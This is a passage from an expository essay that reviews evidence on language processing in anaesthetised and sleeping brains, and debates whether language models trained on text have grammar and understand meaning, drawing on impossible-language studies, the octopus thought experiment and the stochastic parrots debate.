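They also trained a program to detect, from the firing of the cells, whether the current word belonged to a given category, using twelve categories of meaning and eleven parts of speech. The program was right 60.5% of the time for meaning and 56.5% for parts of speech, against 50% for guessing. More than four fifths of the units in each patient distinguished nouns from other words, but only about one in twenty distinguished verbs. These figures come from the first two podcast patients. The researchers later added two more patients and said the new data strengthened the original findings.

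Finally, they replaced the current word's numbers with those of the next word. These also predicted the cells' firing, almost as well as the previous word's numbers did. Sameer Sheth, a neurosurgeon who helped lead the study, told Scientific American that the cells were predicting the next word.

This is the most surprising claim in the study, but at least some of the result has a simpler explanation. Neighbouring words depend on each other. "The" usually comes before a noun or an adjective, and somebody who has just said "dog" is more likely than usual to say "lead". So a cell that responded only to the current word would still carry some information about the next one, without predicting anything. To show prediction, the researchers would need to find that the cells carry more information about the next word than the current word does.

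### What the reviewers doubted

Nature published the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer thought that the first version didn't support its bold conclusions. The podcast results came from two people, and there were no recordings of awake people for comparison. The reviewer also worried about hidden regularities in speech. For example, if speakers tend to leave a slightly longer silence after a noun than after a verb, a cell that responds to silence will seem to distinguish nouns from verbs.

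Besides the two extra patients, the researchers added recordings from ten people who listened to the same podcasts while awake. These people already had fine wires in the hippocampus because doctors were monitoring their seizures. The awake and anaesthetised groups had similar results, which makes it less likely that the anaesthetised patients' results were noise. The similarity does less to address the worry about silences, because both groups heard the same silences in the podcasts.

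Another reviewer questioned a claim in the revised manuscript that upcoming words were easier to decode under anaesthesia than in awake patients. It would be strange if unconscious people predicted speech better, and the reviewer saw the result as a possible sign that the data were noisy or that the cells were encoding something else. The reviewers eventually approved the paper, but the researchers made several of its claims more modest. They changed the title from "learning" in the "unconscious" hippocampus to "plasticity" in the "anaesthetized" hippocampus. In 2025 they wrote that the cells "could reliably detect" odd tones, but they later wrote that the cells "retained some detection" of them.

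Studying the hippocampus also limits what the results can show. One reviewer noted that people who have lost the use of the hippocampus on both sides don't have a specific problem with language. If its cells carry information about word meanings, they probably receive it from elsewhere and use it for something else, such as forming memories. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* states that the findings concern one brain region and one type of anaesthesia, and may not apply to sleep or coma.

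None of the patients remembered the tones or the stories. This is weak evidence that they were unconscious, because anaesthetics can stop people from forming memories, and because soon after the podcast ended the surgeons removed the hippocampus they had been recording from. The state of the rest of the brain is better evidence. The anaesthetists kept the patients' brain activity scores between 45 and 60, on a scale where a fully awake person scores close to 100.

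### Words on the screen for 33 milliseconds

Anaesthesia changes the whole brain at once, so it is hard to tell what causes any difference. Masking hides only a word and leaves people awake. The experimenter shows the word very briefly, with meaningless patterns (the masks) just before and after it, so it is very hard to see. People then respond to a second word that they can see. If the hidden word, called the prime, changes how quickly they respond, their brains must have processed it to some extent.

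Berkovitch and Dehaene (2019), in *Subliminal syntactic priming*, ran five experiments of this kind in French. In the first, the hidden word was shown for 33 milliseconds, and participants pressed one button if the visible word was a noun and another if it was a verb. They took 574 milliseconds on average when the two words were the same type and 580 when they were different. Without the masks, the difference was 29 milliseconds instead of 6.

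Many French verbs end in *-er*, so people might respond to the ending of a hidden word without recognising the word. Berkovitch and Dehaene therefore used similar-looking pairs such as *écuyer* ("rider", a noun) and *écumer* ("to skim", a verb). A reader can tell which is the noun only by knowing the words. The gain suggests that the hidden word activated a stored record of its grammatical type, a kind of record that some patients with transcortical aphasia seem to keep.

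Only the first two experiments used hidden words of the same type as the visible ones. The others tested different grammatical links:

| Experiment | Link between the hidden and the visible word | Participants | Gain | Visibility (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both nouns or both verbs | 16 | 6 ms | 0.03 |
| 2 | The same, with less time between the words | 19 | 7 ms | −0.24 |
| 3 | A usual sequence, such as a pronoun and then a verb | 16 | 7 ms | 0.12 |
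| 4 | The same sequences, even if the number was wrong ("they cooperates") | 24 | 5 ms | 0.21 |
| 5 | Both singular or both plural, even if ungrammatical ("they lemons") | 24 | 17 ms | 0.07 |

All five gains were statistically significant. The last experiment had the largest one, although "they lemons" is not a grammatical phrase in French or English. The hidden word supplied a single feature, plural, which made it easier to classify "lemons" as plural. The evidence for stronger claims about unseen language has been weaker. Berkovitch and Dehaene mention a well-known set of experiments from 2012 in which whole sentences seemed to affect people who couldn't see them, but a later attempt to repeat the result failed.

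### How visible were the hidden words?

After each experiment, the researchers told the participants about the hidden words and asked them to guess the type of each one, taking as long as they liked. In the first experiment 50.6% of the guesses were right. When there were no masks, 93.6% were right. The last column of the table gives the same information as *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well somebody can tell two things apart:

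*d′* = *z*(share of nouns they call nouns) − *z*(share of verbs they call nouns)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A person who guesses says "noun" equally often for nouns and verbs, and scores 0. The 50.6% in the first experiment corresponds to a score of 0.03, and the 93.6% to 3.06.

Most researchers in this field have argued that hidden words were invisible if *d′*, a measure of visibility, doesn't differ significantly from zero. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* by combining 16 experiments on grammar from four studies, with 328 participants. In nine of the experiments, *d′* did not differ significantly from zero. Across all the data, the average *d′* was very unlikely to be zero. It was 0.11, equivalent to about 52 correct guesses in 100, where chance would give 50.

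The separate experiments missed this because they were too small. In the first French experiment, 16 people made 60 guesses each, 960 in total. If they were right 52% of the time, we would expect about 500 correct guesses, compared with 480 from guessing at random, but luck alone often moves the total by 15 or more in either direction. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues estimate that an experiment with 16 people would miss an effect of the average size about two times in three. Power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists, ranged from 13% to 70% across the 16 experiments. Each would have needed about 49 participants to reach the usual target of 80%, and the largest had 39.

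Each person did 240 trials that measured the gain in speed, but only 60 that measured visibility. An experiment designed like this can easily detect a small gain in speed and miss an equally small ability to see the words. The gain could therefore appear unconscious only because the experiment tested speed more thoroughly than visibility.

Researchers also check whether the people who see the hidden words best show the largest gains, and treat the lack of a correlation as evidence that seeing plays no part. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues randomly split each French participant's trials into two halves and compared the scores. In the first four experiments, the reliability of the gains was below 0.1, where 1 is perfect. Gains measured this unreliably can't be expected to correlate with how well people saw the words, or with anything else. After allowing for the noise, the data were compatible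 with any correlation between −1 and 1.

The fairest test is probably to compare the hidden words' effect on speed with their visibility on the same scale. With reaction times converted into *d′*, the effect on speed was 0.113 and visibility was 0.045. The difference was not significant overall. Experiments 2 and 5 did show more effect on speed than on guessing, but in experiment 4 the difference was in the opposite direction.

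This is a serious criticism of the claim that people know nothing about the hidden words, but a weaker argument that they consciously see them. Blindsight patients also guess above chance, but most people don't conclude that the patients can see. Something similar may be true of people who get 52 guesses right in 100. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues distrust what participants say about their own experience, because people may deny having seen a word unless they are very sure of it. That is reasonable, but treating every correct guess as a sign of awareness is also an assumption. The masking experiments give decent evidence that a word's grammatical type can affect somebody who barely sees it, if at all, but it is still open whether the effect is strictly unconscious.

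### What sleepers' brains do with sentences

Wilf, Ramot and colleagues (2016), in *Diminished Auditory Responses during NREM Sleep*, scanned ten Hebrew speakers over two nights, playing them the same recordings when they were awake and when they were in non-dreaming sleep. There were three kinds of recording: ordinary sentences, the same sentences with a made-up word in place of every real one, and speech cut into short pieces and shuffled. (The second kind resembles a sentence about torvels, but without even a familiar "the".)

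Sleep reduced responses more in regions further along the brain's path from sound to language. The thalamus, which relays signals from the ears, responded as strongly as in waking. The primary auditory cortex responded more weakly. In Wernicke's area the response to sentences shrank until it was no different from the response to shuffled noise, and in Broca's area it disappeared. When the participants were awake, both areas had responded most strongly to real sentences.

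Wilf and colleagues judged whether people were asleep mainly from their heart rate, which is less reliable than recording brain waves. When they checked their results by randomly swapping the labels "asleep" and "awake", only the result for the auditory cortex clearly passed. But the pattern agrees with other work. Wilf and colleagues mention an earlier study in which sedation also affected the later stages of language processing more than the earlier ones. Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025), in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep*, note that propofol suppresses responses to changes in longer patterns of sound even at doses too low to make people unconscious. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, a review from 2026, similarly suggests that under propofol sensory areas may keep responding while information fails to spread to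 the rest of the brain.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the hippocampus tracks nouns and meanings under propofol. Part of the explanation may be that scanners average the activity of many cells, while decoding programs look for patterns among individual cells, so a region can respond weakly overall and still carry information. One of Nature's reviewers suggested that the hippocampus recognises patterns whether or not the person is conscious, and that the auditory cortex is more sensitive to the loss of consciousness. But if the later stages of the cortex contribute so little, it isn't clear where the hippocampus gets its information about meaning.

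Kouider, Andrillon and colleagues (2014), in *Inducing Task-Relevant Responses to Speech in the Sleeping Brain*, found that sleepers can do more with a word than register it. They asked 18 people to sort spoken words into animals and objects by pressing a button with the right or left hand. The participants sat in a reclining chair in the dark and were allowed to fall asleep. Once they had stopped responding and their brain waves showed sleep, the researchers switched to a new list of words. The sleepers still pressed a button in 14% of trials, which the researchers excluded. In the rest, electrical activity over the motor areas shifted towards the correct hand although nobody pressed anything. Because the words were new, the sleepers couldn't have been repeating responses they had learned for each word, so their brains must have used something about the words' meaning.

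The participants in this experiment were partly in the lightest stage of sleep, when people may still have some awareness. Kouider and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the new list began only in the next, deeper stage. Participants again prepared the correct hand, though more slowly. But the task here was to tell real words from made-up ones, which doesn't require knowing what a word means. Afterwards they recognised 81.5% of the items they had heard awake and did no better than chance (51.2%) with those they had heard asleep.

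*Episodic long-term memory formation during slow-wave sleep*, a 2024 study, tested people in even deeper sleep by playing them made-up words together with translations. If the words arrived at a particular point in the brain's slow waves, the sleepers later did better than chance when cued to recall the pairs. The study concludes that the translations "must have been understood".

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How sleeping minds decide*, had people answer during naps by smiling or frowning, and detected the answers from the electrical activity of their facial muscles. In the lightest stage of sleep, healthy participants correctly identified 95% of real words and 76% of made-up ones, compared with over 93% of both when awake. Participants with narcolepsy could also answer, though less accurately, during lucid dreams, in which dreamers know they are dreaming. These are the most impressive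 responses from any sleepers, but lucid dreamers are conscious, and people in the lightest sleep may be too.

### Decoding a word and understanding it

A system can contain information about meaning that someone else could read, even if the system doesn't understand it. Jack, who speaks no French, has eardrums that move differently for every French sentence. A good enough program could recover the whole news broadcast from their movements, but nobody would say that Jack or his eardrums understood it. Similarly, a visitor to the Chinese room who reads Chinese could learn all about the hamburger from the papers in the man's hands.

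The recordings from the hippocampus show more than this, because a very simple program, a weighted sum of firing rates, was enough to sort the words by meaning. A weighted sum of eardrum positions would be useless for this, so the brain must already have turned the sounds into activity that depends on the kind of word. That is a large part of understanding speech, and in these patients it apparently took place under anaesthesia.

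This assumes that the cells weren't responding to rhythm, silences or the sound of nouns. A good control would be to play the same patients a podcast in a language they don't know. If the program could still distinguish nouns from other words, it would be picking up the sound. If it could do so only in their own language, it would be much harder to deny that unconscious brains use knowledge of words.

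Even then, most of the analysis deals with words one at a time. "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" contain exactly the same words, and a list of categories wouldn't show whether a brain had worked out who bit whom. The masking experiments went no further than pairs of words, and Kouider's sleepers only had to classify single ones. To show that unconscious people understand sentences, researchers would have to find brain activity that differs between these two sentences but is similar for "The dog bit the postman" and a paraphrase, such as "The postman was bitten by the dog". The embeddings also come from text alone, so a cell that matches them may show no more than the shallow understanding that Casto and colleagues attribute to the language network.

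It also matters whether the brain itself uses the information. In the hippocampus study, we know only that the researchers used it. In Kouider's first experiment, the sleepers' brains used the meaning of a word to choose a hand. This is closer to understanding, but the sleepers had practised the task while awake, and the information served only that task. Their ability to sort animals from objects doesn't suggest that they would have drawn the right conclusion if someone had told them that the building was on fire. In Block's terms, the information that reached the motor areas was not available for reasoning and speech in general.

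*Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG*, a 2025 study, describes two adolescents with severe brain injuries whose brain waves varied with the meaning of the speech they were listening to. The researchers took this as evidence that the two were thinking but couldn't show it. In Houston, the same kind of signal served as evidence of what a brain can do without consciousness. The signal alone doesn't show which interpretation is right. The adolescents' case was different because, in an earlier test, their brains had responded when somebody asked them to try to move.

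Baylor College of Medicine nevertheless concluded that functions such as language comprehension "do not require consciousness". The evidence is fairly good that this is true of recognising words and sorting them by type and rough meaning. There is almost no evidence that it is true of knowing what is said, in the sense of being able to draw conclusions from it and act on it, because the patients couldn't do any of these things. Their failure doesn't show that understanding requires experience either. Propofol takes away a person's experience, but it also disrupts the communication between brain regions on which reasoning and action depend, so we can't tell which loss mattered. An anaesthetist can't produce someone like Jacques's double, who loses only his experience.

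Another difficulty is that doctors judge whether patients are unconscious largely by whether they respond, and people also show that they have understood by responding. If a patient woke up and explained the plot of the podcast, that would be strong evidence that they had understood it, but the anaesthetist would assume that the drug had failed. The sleep experiments have the same problem to a lesser degree. Xia's participants could answer about individual words, so it is hard to be sure they were unconscious. Kouider's deeper sleepers were more clearly unconscious, but the evidence shows only that their brains prepared to press a button.

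## Language models: learning from text alone

Patients under anaesthesia can't answer questions about the podcast they heard, so researchers look for signs of understanding in their nerve cells. Language models answer almost any question, but people doubt that the answers reflect any understanding.

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, as Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. It builds up the probability of a sequence one word at a time:

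P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat, after "the") × P(sat, after "the cat")

A training program improves these probabilities in four steps:

1. It takes some text, such as "the cat sat on the mat", and hides the last word.
2. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose that "mat" gets 20%.
3. The program works out a penalty called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. For 20% the loss is 1.61.
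4. It slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that "mat" becomes more probable. At 50% the loss would be 0.69.

The program repeats this over trillions of words. To write text, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. After this training, companies usually adjust the model further, often using people's ratings of its answers.

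No grammarian writes rules for a language model or defines a noun for it. If it has a grammar, that grammar is somewhere in its parameters. The model also isn't a list of ready-made answers like the one in Block's machine. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10<sup>50</sup> sequences of ten words, so nearly every long passage is new to the model. Searle's argument still applies, because the man in the room could in principle run a model by hand from a rule book that contained only arithmetic.

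### Chomsky's charge

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (March 2023) that programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They contrasted this with children, whose universal grammar limits which languages they can acquire. Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025) notes that the argument sounds contradictory at first, because it dismisses the models as irrelevant to linguistics for learning too well.

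The charge is about universal grammar, and a model could lack the human version of it and still have learned English grammar. Somebody who could learn every human language and a thousand non-human ones might speak perfect English. If the charge is right, models are poor theories of how children learn. That matters a great deal to linguists, but less to whether a model has a grammar.

Chomsky and his co-authors made another prediction, this one about grammar. "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that nobody can reason with John, but they thought a program might take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that he ate something.

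### Impossible languages

In this debate, an impossible language is one whose rules break the pattern of all human languages. Human grammars depend on phrases, so linguists usually make an impossible language with rules that depend on counting words. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) give the example of a rule that swaps the first and third words of a sentence, which turns Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" into "Ideas green colorless sleep furiously". Another of their rules puts a marker exactly three words after each verb, wherever that falls.

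It would be deeply unethical to bring up a child on such a language, as *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out, but researchers can do it to a model. They then compare perplexity, which is calculated from the average loss:

perplexity = e<sup>average loss</sup>

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 20% has a perplexity of 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

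Julie Kallini and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2024. They trained GPT-2, a small model by current standards, on English and on scrambled, "impossible" versions of English. Futrell and Mahowald, who were among Kallini's co-authors, say in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every impossible version was harder to learn. Bowers and Mitchell, who take Chomsky's side, say in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that GPT-2 learned several of them almost as easily as English. Both claims can be true, since according to Bowers and Mitchell only two versions were much harder. One was randomly shuffled words, which have no order to learn. The other used a different scramble for each sentence length, so it was in effect many languages at once.

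Ziv and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Greek. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real language and its impossible versions equally easily, and it sometimes did better on an impossible version. Real languages as a group weren't easier than impossible ones either, because the results differed far more between, say, Finnish and English than between English and scrambled English.

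Other experiments found the opposite. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2's final loss was 0.83 on ordinary text and 1.81 on reversed text. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested learned natural language more easily than the impossible versions.

Training length may be part of the explanation. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) invented languages by interleaving several independent strings of symbols. The useful clue to a word was always between two and nine places back, and the words in between gave no clue. GPT-2 learned all of them to within 1% of the best possible loss, but took longer when the clue was further back. A short experiment can therefore find a large difference that a longer one would not. The model that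 learned reversed text badly seems to have had fewer than 200 recorded training steps, whereas Ziv and colleagues used 3,000.

Size may matter too. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared GPT-2 with much larger models. The table gives the increase in perplexity over ordinary English, treated in the same way:

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) |
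|---|---|---|---|
| Words reversed after a random point | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker placed four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Every other word first, then the rest | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| A fixed scramble for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation. The large models had read trillions of words of ordinary text before they saw any scrambled English, so the experiment resembles teaching a fluent English speaker to read backwards. People can learn to do that, and nobody takes it as evidence that they lack universal grammar. The three models also come from different developers and had different amounts of training, so the columns don't show the effect of size alone. Among the Qwen models, which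 are more comparable, the increase for partly reversed text fell only from 5.5% to 2.9% as the model grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

It is also unclear how well humans pass the test. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment by Musso and others in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as well as the real one. Ziv and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people use different brain regions for the real and impossible versions. Adults who already speak a language may be learning the impossible version as a puzzle rather than as a language.

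Chomsky's charge seems right about languages that reverse or count words, at least if the model gets enough training. It is wrong if it means that models learn everything equally easily, since all of them have more trouble with scrambled languages. But no learner does equally well on everything, so that difficulty is a weak reason to think that models share our limits.

### Does a language model have a grammar?

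Futrell and Mahowald think many linguists dismiss language models because of a bad inference. These linguists reason that models learn from strings of words, and that Chomsky showed in 1957 that statistics about strings can't capture grammar, so models can't have a grammar. But the kind of input a learner gets doesn't determine the kind of knowledge it ends up with. Children learn from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound.

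One way to test a model's grammar is to ask it whether sentences are grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada did this with three models in 2023 and found that the answers were often wrong, changed when they repeated the question, and were biased towards "yes". In 2024, the psychologist Gary Lupyan and others found that ChatGPT-4's judgments matched the accepted norms better than people's did.

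Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, describes a newer and more entertaining test. He and his colleagues asked adults, and GPT-5, to write grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible. The participants then rated how meaningful each sentence was and guessed whether a person or a model had written it. GPT-5's sentences were no more meaningful than the participants', and people were about equally good at identifying the two kinds. Lupyan gives two examples:

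- Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins.
- Burpy trees monkey in mountain poodle.

The second is barely grammatical. Lupyan calls the experiment informal, and a small experiment can easily miss a difference. The result still suggests that GPT-5 can separate grammar from meaning, the skill Chomsky relied on when he wrote about colorless green ideas.

Models trained only to predict text don't seem to have this skill. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, they could write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones. They could write both kinds after a little more training on a small set of instructions and answers that contained no judgements about grammar.

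Lupyan says that models show their grammar before they can explicitly judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Researchers can detect it by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to "the boys are" and "the boys is", without asking it anything. Native speakers also follow rules that they can't state. Lupyan's five-year-old speaks very well but can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

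Some critics use harder tests. Elliot Murphy and others asked models to pretend that "glart" can be a noun for a kind of alien creature or a verb meaning "to please", and then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. (It resembles "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", but the fourth word has an extra *s*, which looks like an agreement error.) Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy had intended and added that the answer might change if "glart" worked like the Spanish *gustar*, where the thing that pleases is the subject. One answer proves little, as Futrell and Mahowald say, but a model that can do this is unlikely to have much trouble with the stubborn John example.

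On Evans's account, tacit knowledge depends on what is inside the model, and correct answers don't show that. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front and say "Is the boy who is smiling tall?" A learner who had seen only simple sentences might conclude that the first "is" moves, which gives "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 study in which neural networks learned a mistaken rule of this kind, based on word order. In 2025 other researchers trained networks on the same data with a more realistic objective, and those networks learned the correct rule, based on phrases.

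Researchers have also looked for phrase structure in the internal states of large models, and changed those states to see whether the output changes as it should. Futrell and Mahowald report that it often does, and that some of the states work across several languages. They admit that the models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. It is hard to deny that the models have a grammar, but these differences leave room for dispute about whether it is the same as ours.

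### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained on text alone has only grammar, however well it converses. That would make it like the student of torvels and dasks. Bender and Koller defined the meaning of an expression as its link to what a speaker wants to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained on text alone is given the expressions but not what speakers wanted to communicate by them.

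They illustrated this with a story. Weil, who profiled Bender for New York magazine, writes that its purpose was to show what language models can and can't do. It goes as follows:

1. A and B, who both speak fluent English, live alone on two desert islands. They find telegraph machines and chat through an undersea cable.
2. O, a very intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is excellent at finding patterns. In time he can predict how B will reply to A.
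3. O cuts the cable and answers A himself. Their small talk goes well, and A doesn't notice.
4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks how B's version turned out. O has no idea what coconuts or ropes are. He may get away with "Cool idea, great job!", because A will read a meaning into it.
5. A bear attacks A. She has some sticks and asks how to defend herself. O can't help.

Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, groups this story with Searle's room and a later story by Bender, in which someone in the National Library of Thailand has every book in Thai but no pictures or translations. The library is similar to Harnad's Chinese dictionary. Unlike Searle's man, whose answers are always perfect, the octopus eventually gives himself away, so Bender and Koller were predicting what models would fail to do.

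The story doesn't show why the octopus fails. He may fail because he has never met a bear, or because A and B never talked about bears. If he had also read every survival guide and engineering textbook, he could probably tell A what to do with the sticks without ever having seen a bear.

The predictions turned out to be wrong. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". The essay describes current models as reasoning at the level of human experts or better in many abstract fields, including research mathematics. So we can't appeal to the octopus's mistakes to show that he doesn't know what the words mean. Whether he does depends on what meaning is, and there are three main arguments that he does.

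### Meaning from roles, from speakers and from training

The first reply comes from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argued in 2022 that there can be meaning without reference. On this view, a word's meaning depends on its role among other concepts. The octopus knows that coconuts grow on palms, fall, crack open and contain milk, and this is a large part of what anyone knows about coconuts. For "mortgage" or "prime number", such relations may be nearly all that anyone knows. This is an inferential theory like Rapaport's, and language models are a much better example of it than his Cassie because their network of relations is far larger.

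Learning from text alone works less well for words that depend on the senses. Casto and colleagues mention evidence that models without sensory input struggle to represent how things look and feel, though other researchers dispute it. If the evidence is right, such a model has only part of the meaning of "coconut", much as Keller did with words for colours.

Another reply is that words inherit their reference from the people who use them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2023 that a model's words might refer in the same way. The octopus got "coconut" from people who had held coconuts, so his word is about coconuts. Gvoždiak describes a related proposal by Reto Gubelmann, who thinks meaning consists in a community's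 norms for using words. Those norms leave traces in text, and a model can learn the norms from those traces.

This is plausible as an account of what the words refer to, but it does little to show that the octopus understands them. The word "coconut" on a photocopy refers to coconuts for the same reason, though the photocopier understands nothing. Putnam couldn't pick out an elm, but he at least knew that it was a tree.

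The third reply, which Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defended in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, is that training itself can ground a model's words. When people rate a model's answers, they reward true ones more than false ones, so training favours internal states that track the world. This is close to Dretske's requirement that learning should have produced the connection between internal states and the world. Schüle disagrees because he thinks this later stage of training mainly controls the output and hardly changes how the model represents language. He points out that earlier models without it handled meaning in much the same way.

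Another weakness of this reply is that people reward what they believe to be true. If everyone who rated the answers thought coconuts were a kind of melon, the model would learn to say so, because its contact with coconuts is second-hand. Training on computer programs is different, since a program runs or crashes regardless of what anyone thinks. So this reply is probably strongest for words like "loop" and "file".

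Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks all such replies are misdirected. He holds that only the human side of a conversation with a model has meaning, because only people can be answerable for what they say. If a model gives too late a time for the last train, the person who relied on it misses the train, and nobody can hold the model responsible. Fenoglio says this will stay true however capable models become, and that no test of behaviour could show otherwise. He leaves open whether future institutions might make machines answerable.

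This is a reasonable account of who is responsible for a model's output, but it is less convincing as an account of understanding. Someone reading a novel alone can understand every word without being answerable to anyone.

### "Stochastic parrots"

The best-known phrase in the debate comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means random.) People have since used the phrase for quite different claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven and gives a verdict on each:

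| Claim about language models | The essay's verdict |
|---|---|
| They only record which words follow which | False, even of GPT-2 |
| They give right answers without the right internal process | Increasingly hard to defend, unless no evidence could count against it |
| Their skill is a surface pattern that collapses in new situations | Weakening as models improve |
| They can't update their beliefs, because their parameters are fixed | False, since they can learn from what is in the conversation |
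| They can't take part in reasoning, because nobody can hold them accountable | Still defensible, but about social status and not ability |
| They have no goals of their own | False if it is a claim that evidence could test |
| They lack something that no test could reveal | Impossible to refute |

The essay argues that people who lose the argument on one claim can switch to another without admitting it. A commenter observes that it leaves out the claim that matters most for the octopus example, that the models' words have no connection with anything outside language.

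The same commenter distinguishes two views. One is the theory that nobody could learn to use language without a body or a social life, and the models are evidence against it. The other makes having a body or a social life part of the definition of using language, so evidence about models is irrelevant to it.

In a 2026 essay clarifying what she had meant, Mitchell distinguishes language models from AI systems and says that AI systems don't count as stochastic parrots. She also defends the phrase as a protection against seeing a human mind behind humanlike text. Her distinction between models and systems is similar to the systems reply to Searle. A product such as ChatGPT combines a language model with other software, so the whole may have abilities that the model lacks.

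### Comprehension tests and what models do now

In 2024 Dentella, Murphy and others reported tests of comprehension rather than grammar. They gave seven models and 400 people short texts with simple questions, and asked the models each question several times. An invented example is "Anna tricked Ben and Carla was tricked by Ben. Did Ben trick Carla?" The people did better than the models, which did about as well as if they had guessed and changed their answers from one attempt to the next.

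Results like these supported the view that models had grammar and little else, but they are now out of date. Futrell and Mahowald wrote in April 2026 that it is hard to maintain that the leading models "do not understand language at all", since people have long and coherent conversations with them. They allow that the models may understand differently from people.

Mistakes on such tests never settled whether a model understands language. Casto and colleagues quote the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have", which many readers accept until they try to say what it means. People process much language shallowly, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand English. Casto and colleagues now name early models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of systems with only shallow understanding. They also say it is hard to separate a command of linguistic patterns from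 the ability to do things with language, because the patterns contain so much knowledge of the world.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how current models use language to reason, write and run code, look things up on the web and work with other agents. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", a program that passes instructions to the model, carries out the actions it chooses and reports the results back. The agent repeats this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is finished, without a person guiding each step.

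Suppose somebody leaves such an agent a note in Chinese saying that the sales figures are now in another folder. The agent will open that folder, whereas the man in the Chinese room stays where he is when given a note in Chinese saying that his door is unlocked. The note's content affects what the agent does next and will affect its later reasoning. In Block's terms, that looks like access to what the note means, at least within the world of files and web pages. The models of 2024 also seemed to regularly confuse who did what to whom, and it would be very hard to write and repair working programs while doing that.

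Many of these models don't learn from text alone. The textbook uses "language model" for systems that also process images, spreadsheets and computer code, and it has a chapter on models that control robots. These come closer to the system described in the robot reply. The octopus argument was about a system that has only text, so it may apply to GPT-2 but not to a model also trained on photographs of coconuts. Searle's answer to the robot reply would apply to the photographs too.

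### Does it matter whether a model is conscious?

Chomsky and his co-authors printed a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT why it couldn't have a personal perspective. It replied that it could "understand and interpret language" but had no subjective experience. Many people take roughly this view of the models. Masley argues only that the models understand. He imagines taking a current model back to 1960 and thinks serious people would immediately say that somebody had built a machine that understands words. If we hesitate to say so, he thinks it is partly because we now worry about treating machines as people.

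Masley also explains that he thinks the word matters because people who deny that a model can "really" think tend to conclude that it will never discover anything or handle an unfamiliar case. Those claims about ability don't follow from a lack of conscious experience, since Jacques's double, if he is possible, can do everything that Jacques can.

Several of the philosophers discussed earlier would say that a model can't understand unless it is conscious. If Searle's connection principle is right and nothing in a model could become conscious, then none of its states is about coconuts or anything else, however well it advises people on catapults. Strawson would have to say the same, and McGinn leans toward that view.

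People on the two sides often agree that current models have no experience, and they reason from it in opposite directions. One argument runs:

1. Current models understand language.
2. They have no experience.
3. So understanding doesn't require experience.

The other argument begins with the claim that understanding requires experience, adds the same second premise, and concludes that the models don't understand. Logic alone can't settle which argument is right. The evidence for the first is that the models do most of what we expect of somebody who understands, and this evidence has grown with every generation. The second depends on a theory of the mind, and the arguments for Searle's and Strawson's theories persuade mainly people who already share their intuitions.

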